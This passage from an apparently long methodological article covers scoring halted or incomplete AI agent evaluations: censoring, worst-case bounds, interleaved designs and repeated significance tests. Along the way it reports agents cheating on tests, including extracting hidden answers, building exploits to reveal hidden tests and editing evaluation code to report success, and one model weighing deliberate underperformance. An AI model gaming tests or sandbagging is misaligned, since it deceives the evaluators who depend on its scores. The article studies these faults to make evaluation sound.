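A range of 75 points is too wide for most decisions, and narrowing it requires assumptions. If the second attempts at short tasks would have succeeded as often as the first, the range becomes 40% to 90%. If the agent also does no better on long tasks than on short ones, the upper bound falls to 80%. Both assumptions are reasonable here, and stating them lets readers decide whether to accept them.

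Applying the control arm's 40% success rate on long tasks to the treatment arm gives a score of exactly 60%, but this assumes the planning instruction has no effect on long tasks, which is part of what the evaluators want to find out. Until they have some long treatment rollouts, the difference between the arms is at least as uncertain as the treatment arm's own score.

### Scoring the rollouts in flight

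Evaluators can count unfinished rollouts as failures, drop them, resume them or model them as censored, meaning that observation ended before the outcome was known. An example with ten rollouts of similar tasks shows how the results differ. Four succeed at minute 30. At minute 40, a power failure cuts off two of the six still running. Of the other four, two succeed at minute 60 and two fail at minute 90.

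Counting the interrupted rollouts as failures gives a success rate of 60%. As with a time limit, this rate is right if the estimand is success within limits fixed in advance, but too low if the question is how often the agent would have succeeded without the power failure. Raghu and colleagues use the same rule when they have no estimate of an interrupted agent's chances, and call it a pessimistic approximation. They also show that the rule changes the target, because the agent then does best by predicting whether it will succeed before the cut-off rather than whether it would eventually succeed.

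Dropping the two interrupted rollouts gives six successes in eight, or 75%. That rate is accurate only if the interrupted rollouts would have done as well as the completed ones. But four of the six successes came before the power failure, and by then the easiest rollouts had already finished. The result also becomes very sensitive to speed. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when time-outs interrupt many rollouts, a small gain in efficiency can produce a large difference in accuracy.

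Evaluators can resume an interrupted rollout and get its actual outcome if the system saved the agent's context and the state of its environment, and if the model, tools and outside services haven't changed. Raghu and colleagues tested part of their method by running many continuations from the same partial trace, which estimates the chance of success from that point.

Restarting from the beginning is easier but, like other retries, it can raise the score if the interrupted attempts were going badly. McFadyen and colleagues restarted every rollout in which a single model call took more than 90 minutes, so their final data contain no such time-outs.

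Modelling the two interrupted rollouts as censored uses the fact that they had run for 40 minutes without ending. Six of the ten rollouts (60%) were still running after minute 30, and half of those whose later outcome is known went on to succeed. Half of 60% is 30%, and adding the 40% that had already succeeded gives an estimated success rate of 70%. This is equivalent to counting one interrupted rollout as a success and the other as a failure.

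This calculation extends the Kaplan-Meier method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958 for estimating survival times when some people leave a study early. Each time an event occurs, the method calculates the share of people still under observation who experienced it. People who leave early count in these calculations until they leave.

The crucial assumption is that censoring is unrelated to outcome. A power failure probably satisfies this assumption, because there is no particular reason to expect the two rollouts it interrupted to do worse than the four that continued. If an operator had cancelled those two because the agents were repeating themselves, both would probably have failed, and 60% would be closer to the truth than 70%.

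The ordinary Kaplan-Meier method also allows for only one kind of ending. This suited *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), which measured how many steps agents took before first making a claim. A claim ended the episode for the agent that made it, and agents that had made no claim by step 20 were censored.

Treating an agent's failures as censored would be a serious mistake, because it means counting them as runs that might still succeed. If five rollouts fail at minute 30 and five others succeed at minute 60, the ordinary method would then estimate an eventual success rate of 100%. Jiang and colleagues avoid this with a competing-risks model, which treats correct and incorrect answers as separate endings. For any token budget, it gives the probability that a response is correct, incorrect or unfinished.

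Censored data can also help show how much work a success takes. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) uses interrupted attempts to set upper bounds on the number of interactions an agent will need to complete a task.

None of these models can supply the missing half of the treatment arm. By minute 25, 24 of its 60 first attempts (40%) had succeeded, 6 (10%) had failed and 30 (50%) were still running. The evaluators can report these shares, but no treatment rollout has run past minute 25, so any curve after that point would come from assumptions alone.

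### When scoring decides the result

A case from June 2026 shows how much such choices can change a result. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

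METR's standard method counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting those attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

These rollouts all finished, and the dispute was over whether a success that the model obtained by cheating should count. The options for handling them are the same as for an unknown outcome, and the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Unlike a success rate, a time horizon has no maximum, so counting every disputed attempt as a success does not give a useful upper bound.

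Leaving the attempts out did not produce a neutral estimate either, because METR then had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, much as the invented treatment arm has no scores for long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing models, mainly from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend rather than from the disputed evaluation.

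### What reading the traces adds

METR had three figures to choose from only because it had looked for cheating. If it had relied on the scores alone, it would have recorded the disputed attempts as successes. Kirgis and colleagues collected many other examples of misleading scores. Some agents changed the evaluation code to report success. A scoring bug also made Claude Sonnet 4.5 appear 16% weaker than it was on one set of software tasks.

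Some behaviour does not affect the score. In one rollout, OpenAI's o3 model looked for a leaked solution and did not find it. In others, it considered performing badly on purpose and then answered honestly.

For their own case study, Kirgis and colleagues read traces from τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. They found faults in half of its 50 tasks. Nine had an expected answer that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the share of tasks solved in all five attempts, averaged across 13 agents, from 20.8% to 40.0%.

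The search behind this doubling began with tasks that almost every agent failed, and the written criteria for its automated check covered only failed rollouts, so it could find rollouts wrongly marked as failures but not those wrongly marked as passes. The two averages imply that agents solved the excluded tasks in all five attempts less than 2% of the time, so removing those tasks was bound to nearly double the score. The faults are real, but a search for undeserved passes might have lowered the corrected score.

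The traces also showed a difference between two agents with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in when a simulated customer pressed it to break the airline's policy. This comparison used 13 tasks, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

Reading traces takes time and money that evaluators could spend on extra rollouts, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a few traces closely is worth more. The case for extra rollouts is much weaker after a halt, since the evaluators may not be able to run anything else.

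*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) separates the main research question, such as whether an agent can solve a coding challenge, from the supporting question of whether the evaluation worked as intended. The 30 treatment traces are far better suited to the supporting question. Reviewers could check whether the agent wrote a plan, whether its tools worked and whether the automatic scores were right. Each corrected score would move both worst-case bounds by 1/120, or just under one percentage point.

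The traces of the unfinished rollouts could also show whether the agents working on long tasks were making progress or repeating the same steps. That would help the evaluators decide which assumptions about the missing outcomes are plausible, but a reviewer's guess about how a rollout would have ended is a forecast and does not belong among the scores.

### Limits that hide what an agent can do

AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives evidence of how far a token limit can understate what an agent can do. Models solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. A longer exercise, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

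The reason is another form of length selection. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, agents needed more tokens on tasks that would take a skilled person longer. A fixed token budget therefore runs out first on the longest tasks, while short tasks still get a full attempt. For frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. These horizons were estimated at an 80% success rate, so they are not comparable with METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

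A low token limit can also hide progress, because newer models gain the most from larger budgets. For models from the past year, AISI's estimated trend in cyber ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

A larger token budget does not always help much. McFadyen and colleagues, whose paper presents some of the research behind AISI's article, compared typical published budgets with much larger ones. On FrontierMath, which contains difficult mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average. However, they used only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, which contains software tasks, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens also added only 0.3 points.

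The starting budget matters when comparing such figures. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks from raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of only 1.3 points on TerminalBench, one of the benchmarks AISI used, but they started from 7.3 million tokens, the top of the range that published tests use.

Both sources recommend reporting performance as a curve over different budgets instead of a single score. At each budget, an agent that has not yet succeeded counts as zero. This is a fair way to treat unfinished rollouts because the budget is stated with the result. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is a lower bound on what the agent can do.

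A flat curve is harder to interpret. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak if the gain between half the maximum budget and the maximum is less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in budget. They caution that a plateau may reflect how they ran the test. The invented evaluation would produce a false plateau if each rollout had a limit of 160 minutes. Its success rate would reach 40% at minute 20 and stay there until the limit, because every long rollout would still be running. Another 20 minutes would raise it to 60%. Most benchmarks have a wider mix of task lengths and a smoother curve, but evaluators should still check which tasks are unfinished before treating a plateau as the limit of an agent's ability.

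## Why an unfinished treatment comparison misleads

When the hypothetical evaluation stops, 72 of 120 control rollouts (60%) and 24 of 30 treatment rollouts (80%) have succeeded. The planning instruction so far appears to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, although its true effect is zero.

A standard significance test makes the comparison more misleading. If the evaluators treat every rollout as independent, the difference has a standard error of 8.6 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 37 points. The interval excludes zero, so the gain counts as statistically significant (p-value of about 0.02). But the test accounts only for chance, and this gap comes from the difference in task mix.

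| Rollouts compared | Control | Treatment | Difference | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All completed | 72 of 120 (60%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | +20 points | +3 to +37 (95% interval) |
| Short tasks only | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 0 | −18 to +18 (95% interval) |
| Long tasks only | 24 of 60 (40%) | None | Unknown | No estimate |
| Full planned set | 72 of 120 (60%) | 20% to 95% | Unknown | −40 to +35 (worst-case bounds) |

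### What the short tasks can answer

Comparing the arms on short tasks alone removes the false gain. Both succeed 80% of the time, so the difference is zero, give or take about 18 points. This comparison is fair, but it covers only the 30 short tasks, while the estimand covers all 60.

The missing half could easily change the result. A written plan might help most on long tasks, where an agent has more chances to make mistakes, or it might use up effort that those tasks need. If the instruction raised success on long tasks from 40% to 60% and had no effect on short tasks, the effect across all tasks would be +10 points. If it instead cut success on long tasks to 20%, the effect would be −10 points. The halted run would have produced the same 150 scores in either case, because no long treatment rollout had finished.

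Worst-case bounds show how little the scores establish about the full effect. Let N be the number of planned rollouts per arm, k the successes in an arm and u its missing outcomes, with T for treatment and C for control. The lowest possible difference assumes that every missing treatment outcome is a failure and every missing control outcome a success, and the highest assumes the reverse:

(k_T − k_C − u_C)/N ≤ full difference ≤ (k_T + u_T − k_C)/N

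The control arm has no missing outcomes, so the lower bound is (24 − 72)/120, or −40 points. The upper bound is (24 + 90 − 72)/120, or +35.

No result from the 30 treatment rollouts could have settled the direction of the effect. If all 30 had succeeded, the bounds on the effect would have been −35 to +40 points, and if all 30 had failed, −60 to +15. To show a benefit without further assumptions, the treatment arm would need more than 72 successes, but it finished only 30 rollouts.

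The distance between the bounds is (u_T + u_C)/N, the sum of the two arms' missing shares. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, excluded roughly 27% of attempts because of infrastructure failures. If two agents each lost that share of their planned rollouts, the bounds on the difference between them would span about 54 percentage points, even though the losses were equal.

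The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that such bounds often include zero. This can happen with much less missing data than in the invented evaluation. In an example from *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024), the treatment doubles the chance of the outcome and about 21% of outcomes are missing. The simple estimate is large and positive, but the bounds still allow a negative effect.

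### Arms that finish different tasks

Evaluators can detect a difference in task mix without a statistical model by recomputing the complete arm's average over only the tasks that the unfinished arm completed. In the example, this raises the control arm's average from 60% to 80%, which accounts for the entire apparent gain.

An unfinished evaluation misleads less when only a few problems are missing. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-Bench-Verified when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure difficulties. Depending on the results of the 23 missing problems, a model's score on all 500 could vary by at most 4.6 percentage points. That could change which of two closely scored models ranks higher, but the two could still be compared fairly on the 477 problems if both had run them.

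Weighting task types by their planned shares can correct the task mix once both arms have completed rollouts of every type. At minute 25 the treatment arm has no completed rollouts of long tasks, so weighting can't correct the mix without new ones.

A comparison can be unfair even when the task lists are identical, because a treatment can change which rollouts finish. In experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues, the share of rollouts that submitted an answer ranged from 0% to 100% across configurations on three of the four tasks. Looking only at submitted answers would therefore compare nearly all of one agent's attempts with a selected few of another's.

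A method called Lee bounds deals with part of this problem. Suppose two arms attempt the same 100 tasks under a time limit. The control arm finishes 60 and succeeds in 45 (75%). Planning slows the agent down, so the treatment arm finishes 50 and succeeds in 40 (80%). If planning never helps a rollout finish in time, the control arm also finishes all 50 tasks that the treatment arm finishes. The other 10 completed control rollouts are on tasks that the treatment arm doesn't finish.

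The evaluators do not know which 10 these are. If all 10 succeeded, the control arm's success rate on the remaining 50 is 35 out of 50, or 70%. If all 10 failed, it is 45 out of 50, or 90%. The effect of planning on tasks that finish with or without it lies between −10 and +10 points, so planning may not help on those tasks, despite the simple 5-point advantage.

The bounds do not apply to the 50 tasks that the treatment arm did not finish. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) makes the same distinction for surveys that lose participants. In its data on the value of farm animals, Lee bounds put the effect between $318 and $714, but only for people who would have answered the follow-up survey whichever arm they were in.

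### When people leave one arm

An experiment on software developers by METR (2026) shows how selective loss of data can undermine a comparison. It measured time per task for people using AI tools, so its numbers do not carry over to agent success rates, but the pattern of missing data does.

METR's first experiment, with data from early 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 57 developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly chose whether they could use AI on it. For the ten developers who had taken part before, the estimated change in time with AI was −18% (confidence interval −38% to +9%). For the 47 new developers, it was −4% (−15% to +9%).

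In February 2026 METR concluded that these data gave an unreliable signal. More developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the selection effect. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

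A task that a developer never submits is missing from both arms, so the comparison remains fair for the submitted tasks but leaves out many on which AI would have helped most. Restricting the invented evaluation to short tasks has a similar effect. But a task that a developer abandons after the assignment is missing from only one arm. If the abandoned tasks would have taken especially long without AI, the arm without AI looks faster than it should, and the estimate understates the benefit of AI.

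METR considered the unfinished tasks a less severe problem than the refusals and withheld tasks. It believed its estimates were likely a lower bound on the true speedup, but could not say how far the true speedup exceeded them. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), adjusted the overall speedup for selection, which raised it from about 6% to 20%. Its author chose inputs that favoured a large speedup and did not offer the result as a best guess. The adjustment shows how strongly the estimated speedup depends on assumptions about the missing tasks and developers.

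METR responded by changing the experiment. Its listed options include shorter, more intensive sessions, higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers do not choose. Agent evaluators have an advantage because an agent cannot decline to enter a trial. However, time limits, refusals or crashes can still remove outcomes from one arm after assignment.

### Arms that run at different times

All the control rollouts in the example ran before any treatment rollouts. Anything else that changed between the two phases would appear as part of the treatment effect, even if both phases had finished.

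Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns against running every baseline trial in the morning and every trial of the new method in the afternoon, because background load, temperature and network conditions vary over the day. *Duet Benchmarking* (2020) reports that Abedi and Brecht used A/A tests, which compare a system with itself, to show that regular patterns of interference on shared machines could look like a difference in performance, depending on the order of the trials.

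*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that providers change their safety policies and serving systems, and replace hosted models without notice. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models for 18 months on one task, predicting an electronic property of materials. A change by the provider on 20 November 2024 shifted the prediction error substantially within a day.

The scorer can change too. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated an experiment that used GPT-4o as a judge, with the same protocol and dated version of the model. The measured effect averaged 1.18 on the paper's scale in May 2026, but was zero in all eight repetitions in June. The paper attributes the difference to an unannounced update, but it documents only one case and infers the cause.

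Giving both arms the same tasks does not remove this kind of error, because every pair then consists of an earlier rollout and a later one. Chen (2026) encountered this problem in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*. The study translated an agent's policy, tool descriptions and error messages into Chinese, separately and together, and measured how often the agent stalled. It stalled in 0.65% of rollouts with only the tool descriptions translated and in 1.76% with all three. The difference of 1.11 percentage points was statistically significant (95% interval 0.36 to 1.86).

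Chen nevertheless declined to rank the two conditions because they had run at least a day apart and the provider offered no fixed version of the model. The design also had only a 17% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, and significant results from such weak designs tend to exaggerate the true difference. Chen proposed rerunning the conditions in the same period with their order reversed.

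Evaluators can look for signs of drift in the control arm, for example a score that falls from the first hour to the last on similar tasks, or errors that cluster at a certain time. But a stable control phase does not show that conditions stayed the same afterwards. The best repair is to rerun some control rollouts alongside the unfinished treatment arm and compare them with the old ones, which is impossible if the provider has withdrawn the model.

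A change in the scorer is easier to repair because the traces still exist. The evaluators can rescore both arms in one session, with the arms in mixed order. The order matters because a judge model's ratings can depend on what it has just rated. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) first used a fixed schedule that could not rule out drift or carryover between calls, then repeated the comparison with an order that balanced both. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) analyses similar effects and compares random shuffling with a Williams design, in which each item appears equally often in each position and directly after each of the others.

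### Arms that run on different machines

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how much the machines running an evaluation can change its score. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. The strictest setting stopped a container, the isolated environment in which an agent works, as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory or processing power. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

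Raising the resource ceiling to three times the recommendation cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate barely changed because most of the agents that had crashed were not on course to succeed anyway. Raising it further increased success by almost 4 points while reducing errors by only another 1.6 points, because agents could now use approaches that needed more memory. On one statistical task, some models began by installing a large set of standard packages, and under tight limits they ran out of memory before writing any of the solution.

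Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where giving agents five times the baseline memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Its engineers had also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the provider's response time changes with traffic, but they had not measured this.

Restarting a halted evaluation on whatever machines are available can bias the comparison. If the control arm ran under strict limits and the treatment arm resumed without any, a treatment with no effect could appear to gain 6 points. With 240 rollouts, that gain would be too small to distinguish from noise. A larger evaluation would detect it, and the team might attribute it to the treatment.

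Dropping infrastructure errors can also distort the comparison in the opposite direction. Suppose an agent solves 60% of all tasks, and every rollout that crashes would have failed anyway. If crashes affect 5.8% of tasks, dropping them raises the agent's score to 63.7%. If they affect 0.5%, its score rises to only 60.3%. The arm on the less reliable machines would then appear 3.4 points better. Comparing the arms' error rates is a quick way to spot this.

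When the setting affects only crashes, evaluators can make the comparison less misleading by reporting two scores, one that counts crashed rollouts as failures and one that leaves them out. They cannot tell from the scores how an agent would have used memory it never had. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match.

### Lost pairs

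The halted arms in the example still have 30 tasks in common, so the evaluators can compare them task by task. Failures that hit each arm separately can leave few shared tasks even when both arms keep plenty of data. For example, if separate faults destroy the results for a random half of the 60 tasks in each arm, each arm keeps 30 tasks, but the two arms share only 15 on average.

The evaluators could compare all 30 tasks in one arm with all 30 in the other, or compare only the 15 tasks that appear in both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* shows how much precision matching adds. With n tasks in each arm, the variance of the paired difference equals that of the unpaired difference minus 2Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where the covariance measures how closely the two agents' scores vary together across tasks. If the task scores have a correlation of 0.5, 15 matched tasks give the same precision as 30 unmatched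 tasks per arm. Using only the matched tasks would also remove the chance imbalance in which tasks each arm includes.

Two benchmarks apply this rule from the start. *Async-RBench* (2026) plans 600 rollouts per agent in each of two conditions, and its paired analysis includes only pairs with valid scores in both. It repeats an attempt only if a documented infrastructure fault prevented scoring, and any incomplete average must be reported with the number of tasks and rollouts it includes. *SpecPath* (2026), a test of coding agents, also excludes attempts with infrastructure faults and reports how many it excluded. It still counts time-outs, empty answers and incorrect code as failures, which prevents a team from dropping them as missing data.

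Repeated attempts do not make up for a shortage of shared tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two configurations on five tasks, with three attempts at each. The correct analysis combines the attempts into one score per task, which leaves five pairs. The test statistic was 2.41, below the 2.776 needed for significance with five pairs. The threshold for fifteen independent pairs would have been about 2.14, so an analyst who counted attempts as separate pairs would have used far too low a threshold.

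Krishnamachari calls this mistake pseudoreplication and gives the example of a million data packets from a single simulation, which amount to one experiment. The 18-point interval for short tasks in the invented evaluation involves a similar simplification, because it was calculated as if the control arm's two attempts at each task were independent. If short tasks vary in difficulty, the two attempts are related, and the evaluators should use one difference between treatment and control per task.

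### Rollouts that affect each other

A comparison normally assumes that one rollout does not affect another's result. That assumption fails if agents share files, accounts or a request limit. For example, an agent might leave a half-finished solution in a shared directory, and the next agent given the same task might find it.

A halt can change how much rollouts interfere with each other. When 60 rollouts run at once, they compete for the same services. If the team later resumes the treatment arm ten rollouts at a time, those agents may get faster responses and fewer time-outs than the control agents did. There is reason to suspect interference if scores vary with the number of rollouts running at once or with their starting order.

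Analysis can rarely undo such effects, because the log of one rollout may not show what another agent changed. Evaluators can exclude rollouts with visible contact, but this may disproportionately remove certain behaviour, such as a tendency to explore the file system. Preventing the effects is more reliable. *SpecPath*, for example, gives each attempt a new session and a clean workspace, and checks the answer in another clean workspace.

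### Scores that nobody has reviewed

The halt in the example also prevented Phase 3, the human review. Scoring errors do not always cancel when one arm's score is subtracted from the other's. Chen found a large error that affected the two arms unequally.

The study used τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that compares the database an agent leaves behind with the database after a correct solution. The benchmark's scoring function carried out the correct solution in the agent's database and never restored the agent's version. This caused no errors in the benchmark's own program, which read the result only once. Chen's program scored each rollout again after the rollout had ended, so it checked the correct solution instead of the agent's work.

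Across 4,320 rollouts, the recorded success rate was 94.3%, and the corrected rate was 65.5%. The correction lowered each agent's rate by between 24 and 34 percentage points and changed which agent ranked first. The false scores would therefore have distorted a comparison between two of these agents by up to about 10 points.

A team could repair this error after a halt. Chen replayed the agents' recorded tool calls in a clean database and scored the results, without calling any model. The method requires a complete record of the calls and an environment that the evaluators can reset. Two simple checks would have caught the fault earlier: scoring the same finished rollout twice to confirm that the result is the same, and confirming that scoring leaves the agent's final state unchanged.

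Other faults can be corrected only with new rollouts. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, audited traces from SWE-bench Pro and found that in 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successes, the system had retrieved an existing fix instead of working one out. After Cursor closed off the project history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The gap between the two grew from 12.4 to 19.0 points. These are a vendor's figures, but they illustrate why reading traces may reveal a fault without revealing the correct difference between systems, since nobody can tell from a trace whether an agent that looked up the answer would have solved the task without it.

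The evaluators in the example can still review all 150 completed rollouts. They should review both arms by the same rules and, where possible, without knowing which arm a trace belongs to. If they check only the surprising treatment successes, they will lower one arm's score and leave equally doubtful successes in the other.

### Too few rollouts

A fair comparison may still be too small to be useful. The short tasks in the example show no difference, but the interval allows an effect of 18 points in either direction. An effect that large could raise the agent's success rate from 80% to 98%, or lower it to 62% and nearly double its failures. The scores therefore don't support the conclusion that "planning made no difference on short tasks."

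More rollouts of the same kind narrow the interval slowly. If the second attempts at short tasks, 30 in all, had finished, the interval would still have been about 14 points either way. Narrowing it to 5 points either way would take roughly 490 short rollouts in each arm. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that, with typical variation between passes, detecting a 5-point gain on their 500-task benchmark takes two complete passes, or 1,000 rollouts, per agent.

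Because the only problem here is too little data, the evaluators can report the interval and add rollouts later, provided the model and conditions have not changed. Adding more short rollouts would not make up for the missing long ones.

### Interleaving the arms

The evaluators could have avoided most of these problems by running both arms together. In a randomised block design, evaluators divide the planned set into blocks that each contain both arms, and randomise which tasks go into each block and the order in which the rollouts start. Krishnamachari recommends this design for any experiment whose conditions vary over time.

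In the example, a block could contain 15 short and 15 long tasks, with one rollout of each task in each arm. That makes 60 rollouts, the most the system can run at once. Two blocks cover all 60 tasks, and two more supply the second attempts. For simplicity, each block finishes before the next one starts.

The original halt came 25 minutes into Phase 2, 4 hours and 5 minutes after the evaluation started. By then the first block would have finished, and the second would have been running for 65 minutes. The second block's short rollouts would have scores, but its long ones would still be running.

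| Completed at the halt | Control, one arm per phase | Treatment, one arm per phase | Control, interleaved | Treatment, interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short rollouts | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Long rollouts | 60 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Expected plain average | 60% | 80% | 67% | 67% |
| Expected average, lengths weighted equally | 60% | No estimate | 60% | 60% |

The interleaved run also has too many short rollouts, so the plain average overstates the success rate, but by the same amount in both arms, and the expected difference is zero. Weighting short and long tasks equally corrects both averages and gives a difference of zero, with a 95% interval of about 20 percentage points either way. This estimate is imprecise, but it covers the whole range of tasks in the estimand.

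The interleaved run does this with fewer completed rollouts, 90 instead of 150. Its worst-case bounds are wider, at −62.5 to +62.5 points, because they allow for any pattern of missing outcomes, including one in which every missing treatment rollout succeeds and every missing control rollout fails. Random assignment to blocks makes such a pattern implausible, because the halt interrupts the same tasks in both arms. The sequential run provides no comparable basis for assumptions about the missing treatment rollouts.

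This protection is incomplete if planning makes rollouts slower, because the treatment arm would then have fewer completed rollouts in the interrupted block. The evaluators could instead use only the first block, in which all 60 rollouts ended, and accept a wider interval. A model update between blocks would affect both arms, so it could change the size of the treatment effect but would not by itself produce a false one.

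Waiting for each block to finish leaves half the system idle most of the time, so the full evaluation would take 12 hours, compared with 7 hours and 20 minutes for the two original phases. The evaluators could shorten the evaluation by starting matched pairs from the next block as places open up. More short rollouts would then finish early, but in both arms.

Interleaving also makes the run harder to operate. The software has to switch the instruction for each rollout and record the arm correctly, because mislabeled rollouts would mix the conditions. Balancing each block by length requires a reasonable estimate of how long tasks take, perhaps from a pilot. If the environment is not isolated, treatment agents can also affect control agents running at the same time. Running the arms in separate phases reduces that contact but confounds the treatment with time.

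If the run finishes, the interleaved design has as many rollouts in each arm as the sequential one, so its precision is about the same. Its main drawback is operational, and it protects against a halt that the evaluators cannot predict.

### Whether some data are better than none

A team that has run 150 rollouts and must decide about the planning instruction without perfect data can reasonably use the interleaved result, which is better than no evidence. The estimate is weak, but its errors come mainly from chance and are as likely to favour one arm as the other. If the team combines it with earlier evidence or adds more blocks, the estimate will tend to move towards the truth.

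The 20-point gain does not improve in this way. If the evaluators repeated the sequential run ten times, halting at the same point each time, and pooled the scores, the average gain would still be 20 points. The interval would narrow to about 15 to 25 points, which would make the false result look more convincing. Using this result as evidence of a benefit could be worse than having no comparison, because a team with no comparison knows it has to rely on something else.

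METR's developer study falls between these two cases. METR had reasons to think that most of the missing tasks would have shown a larger speedup, so it could usefully treat its estimate as a probable lower bound, even without knowing the size of the error. In the invented evaluation, the evaluators can see from the control arm that the extra short tasks inflate the treatment average, so 20 points is too high an estimate of the instruction's effect on short tasks. But they do not know whether the effect on all 60 tasks is positive or negative.

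A team can improve a weak estimate by running more of the same rollouts, but to fix the halted treatment arm it has to run the long tasks. *ParEvalLayer* (2026) proposes a system that reports a partial comparison only if the comparison satisfies a policy chosen in advance, including a rule on which tasks it must cover. Otherwise, the system leaves the comparison unresolved. Any rule that required long tasks in both arms would have kept the 20-point gain from being reported.

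## When the results themselves cause the stop

Interleaving the arms protects a comparison when the evaluation stops for a reason unrelated to its results, such as a power failure, but not when evaluators stop it because of what they see in the scores or traces. Statisticians call the second case informative stopping. It distorts the estimate because the timing of the stop depends on the outcomes.

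An evaluator can tell the two situations apart by asking whether the run would have stopped at the same moment if the outcomes had been different. A power failure would have stopped it regardless of the outcomes. But if a team stopped the run because the treatment arm was well ahead, it would have continued had that arm been less lucky.

### Stopping when a difference looks convincing

The interleaved version of the invented evaluation has four blocks of 60 rollouts. Each block has 30 rollouts per arm and an equal mix of short and long tasks. Suppose the evaluators test for a difference between the arms after every block and stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. The planning instruction has no effect, so any significant difference is a false positive.

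At the first look, the chance of a false positive is 5%. If the difference is not significant, the evaluators run the second block and test all the data again. In about 3.3% of runs, the difference first becomes significant at this second look, which raises the total false positive rate to 8.3%. By the fourth look, it is 12.6%. These false positives would often have disappeared with more data, but a team that stops at the first significant result never collects it.

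Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and Beverley Rowe published the classical calculations in 1969. The table gives the error rates for equally spaced looks, most of them taken from Zhang's lecture notes, *Early Stopping of Clinical Trials*.

| Looks at the data | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 4 | 12.6% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | 19.3% |
| 20 | 24.6% |
| 100 | 37.4% |

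Each extra look adds less to the false positive rate than the one before, because most of the data are the same. Five tests on separate data would produce at least one false positive 22.6% of the time, compared with 14.2% for five looks at the same growing dataset. But the rate keeps rising with every look. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that a team that can collect unlimited data and stops at the first p-value below a fixed threshold can have a false positive rate of 100%.

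Simulations give similar figures. Skovlund (1998), in *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials*, simulated trials of two equally good treatments and found an error rate of about 14% with five looks. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), the error rate in a simulated comparison of two groups of school pupils reached 19.5% by the tenth look and 37.6% by the hundredth.

The classical figures assume normally distributed data. The inflation is smaller with pass-or-fail outcomes and a look after every pair. A table in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives error rates of 5.5% after 10 pairs and 22.7% after 100. The inflation is smaller because a few pass-or-fail outcomes cannot easily produce a low p-value. If each pair is equally likely to favour either arm, even five in a row for the same arm give a p-value of 6.25%. Looking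 after every 30 pairs, as in the example, gives error rates closer to the classical figures.

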